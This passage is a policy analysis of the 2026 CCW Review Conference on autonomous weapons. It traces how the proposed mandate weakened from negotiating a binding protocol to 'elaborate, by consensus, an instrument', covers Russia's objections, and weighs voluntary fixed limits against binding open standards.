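A week before that committee vote, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the Review Conference's committees, had proposed a mandate to negotiate. States would meet for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and complete a draft protocol by the end of those meetings. The group of seven had wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

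The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the proposal through the week. Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises the result, but the account is useful because it records how the wording changed.

| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
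| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
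| Adopted on Saturday 21 November | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing the delegation to agree to any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

Under the decision, the Group of Governmental Experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

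The new mandate is some progress on the 2023 one, which asked only for *elements* of an instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025). States now want the instrument itself, so another list of elements will not be enough. But the group still works by consensus, so any state can object to the text in 2028, just as it could object to the word "negotiate" in 2026.

The CCW has failed in a similar way before. According to United Nations records, Austria expressed concern at the 2006 Review Conference that states had not agreed on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines after five years of intensive work. Experts had produced recommendations, and Austria wanted them to become binding rules.

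### What this means for the wording

The group now has to choose its wording without knowing whether the text will be legally binding. This could make governments more cautious, since a phrase that seems harmless in a voluntary framework might end up in a binding protocol. But if states come to expect a voluntary text, they could find fixed limits easier to accept, because exceeding a voluntary limit would not break the law.

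Russia seems to object to the content of the rules as well as their legal force. In November, it reportedly objected to mentioning prohibitions and restrictions even after the draft no longer promised a binding treaty.

If supporters can get only a precise voluntary text or a vague binding one, it is not obvious which they should choose. Suppose a voluntary framework includes the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. A government that ignored the ban would break no law, but other states could use the weapon's target profile to show that it had broken its commitment. An army could also add the ban to its weapon reviews immediately. A protocol requiring "appropriate human judgement" would bind its parties, but a breach would be difficult to prove until armies and courts had given the phrase a more definite meaning.

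Supporters could also leave the CCW, and Løvold expects those who are serious about binding rules to do so. The mine ban and the cluster munitions convention both came from negotiations outside it, where no single state had a veto. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either treaty and would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

Fixed limits would suit a treaty without the largest users of autonomous weapons better than an open standard would. States that renounce weapons triggered by the presence of a person can apply that rule from the first day, regardless of who else has joined. An open standard gets much of its meaning from practice and disagreement among many armies, and such a treaty would have much less practice to draw on. States could also agree outside the CCW to ban autonomous weapons that target people, while continuing to negotiate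 a standard for other autonomous weapons in Geneva until 2028.
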